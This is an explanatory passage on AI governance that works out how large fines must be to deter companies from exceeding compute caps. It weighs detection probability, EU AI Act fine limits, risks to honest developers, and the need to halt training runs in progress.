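A fine deters a company that cares only about profit if:

fine > value of excess use ÷ probability of detection

If the excess use is worth $10 billion and the company has a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $20 billion to deter it. With a fine of exactly $20 billion, the company has an even chance of gaining $10 billion or losing $10 billion. If the regulator also confiscates the $10 billion gain, the fine only has to exceed $10 billion.

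The probability has to include the chances of proving the case and collecting the fine. If the regulator has a 50% chance of detecting a violation and an 80% chance of winning in court, the combined probability is 40% and the fine must exceed $25 billion. Better audits allow smaller fines. With the random checks' 78% chance of detection and certain success in court, a fine of about $13 billion would be enough.

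The EU's AI Act allows much smaller fines. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi. At that rate, its annual turnover would be about $67 billion and the maximum fine about $2 billion. If the chance of detection were 50%, that fine would deter excess use worth up to $1 billion. A company would need a turnover of about $667 billion before the EU could fine it $20 billion. The Act's fines enforce duties such as testing and reporting, so a law that capped compute would need a different scale of fines.

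Very large fines also affect companies that obey the law. If an honest developer has a 1% chance of a wrongful $20 billion fine, its expected cost is $200 million, and it may avoid any safety research that an auditor could mistake for capability work. The regulator would do better to reserve the largest fines for clear violations, such as hidden chips or falsified logs. If the dispute is only about how to classify an experiment, the regulator could deduct the compute it used from the developer's next allowance.

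A fine may also fail to deter a company that could not pay it, as with the bankrupt paper mill in Maine, or one whose managers expect to win a race worth more than any penalty. And no fine can undo a dangerous training run. For caps on research, the regulator therefore also needs the power to stop a run in progress and to keep the company from using the resulting model. Stopping a run in progress requires frequent reports. With the quarterly reports that California's advisers propose, a company could start and finish a six-week run before the regulator heard about it.
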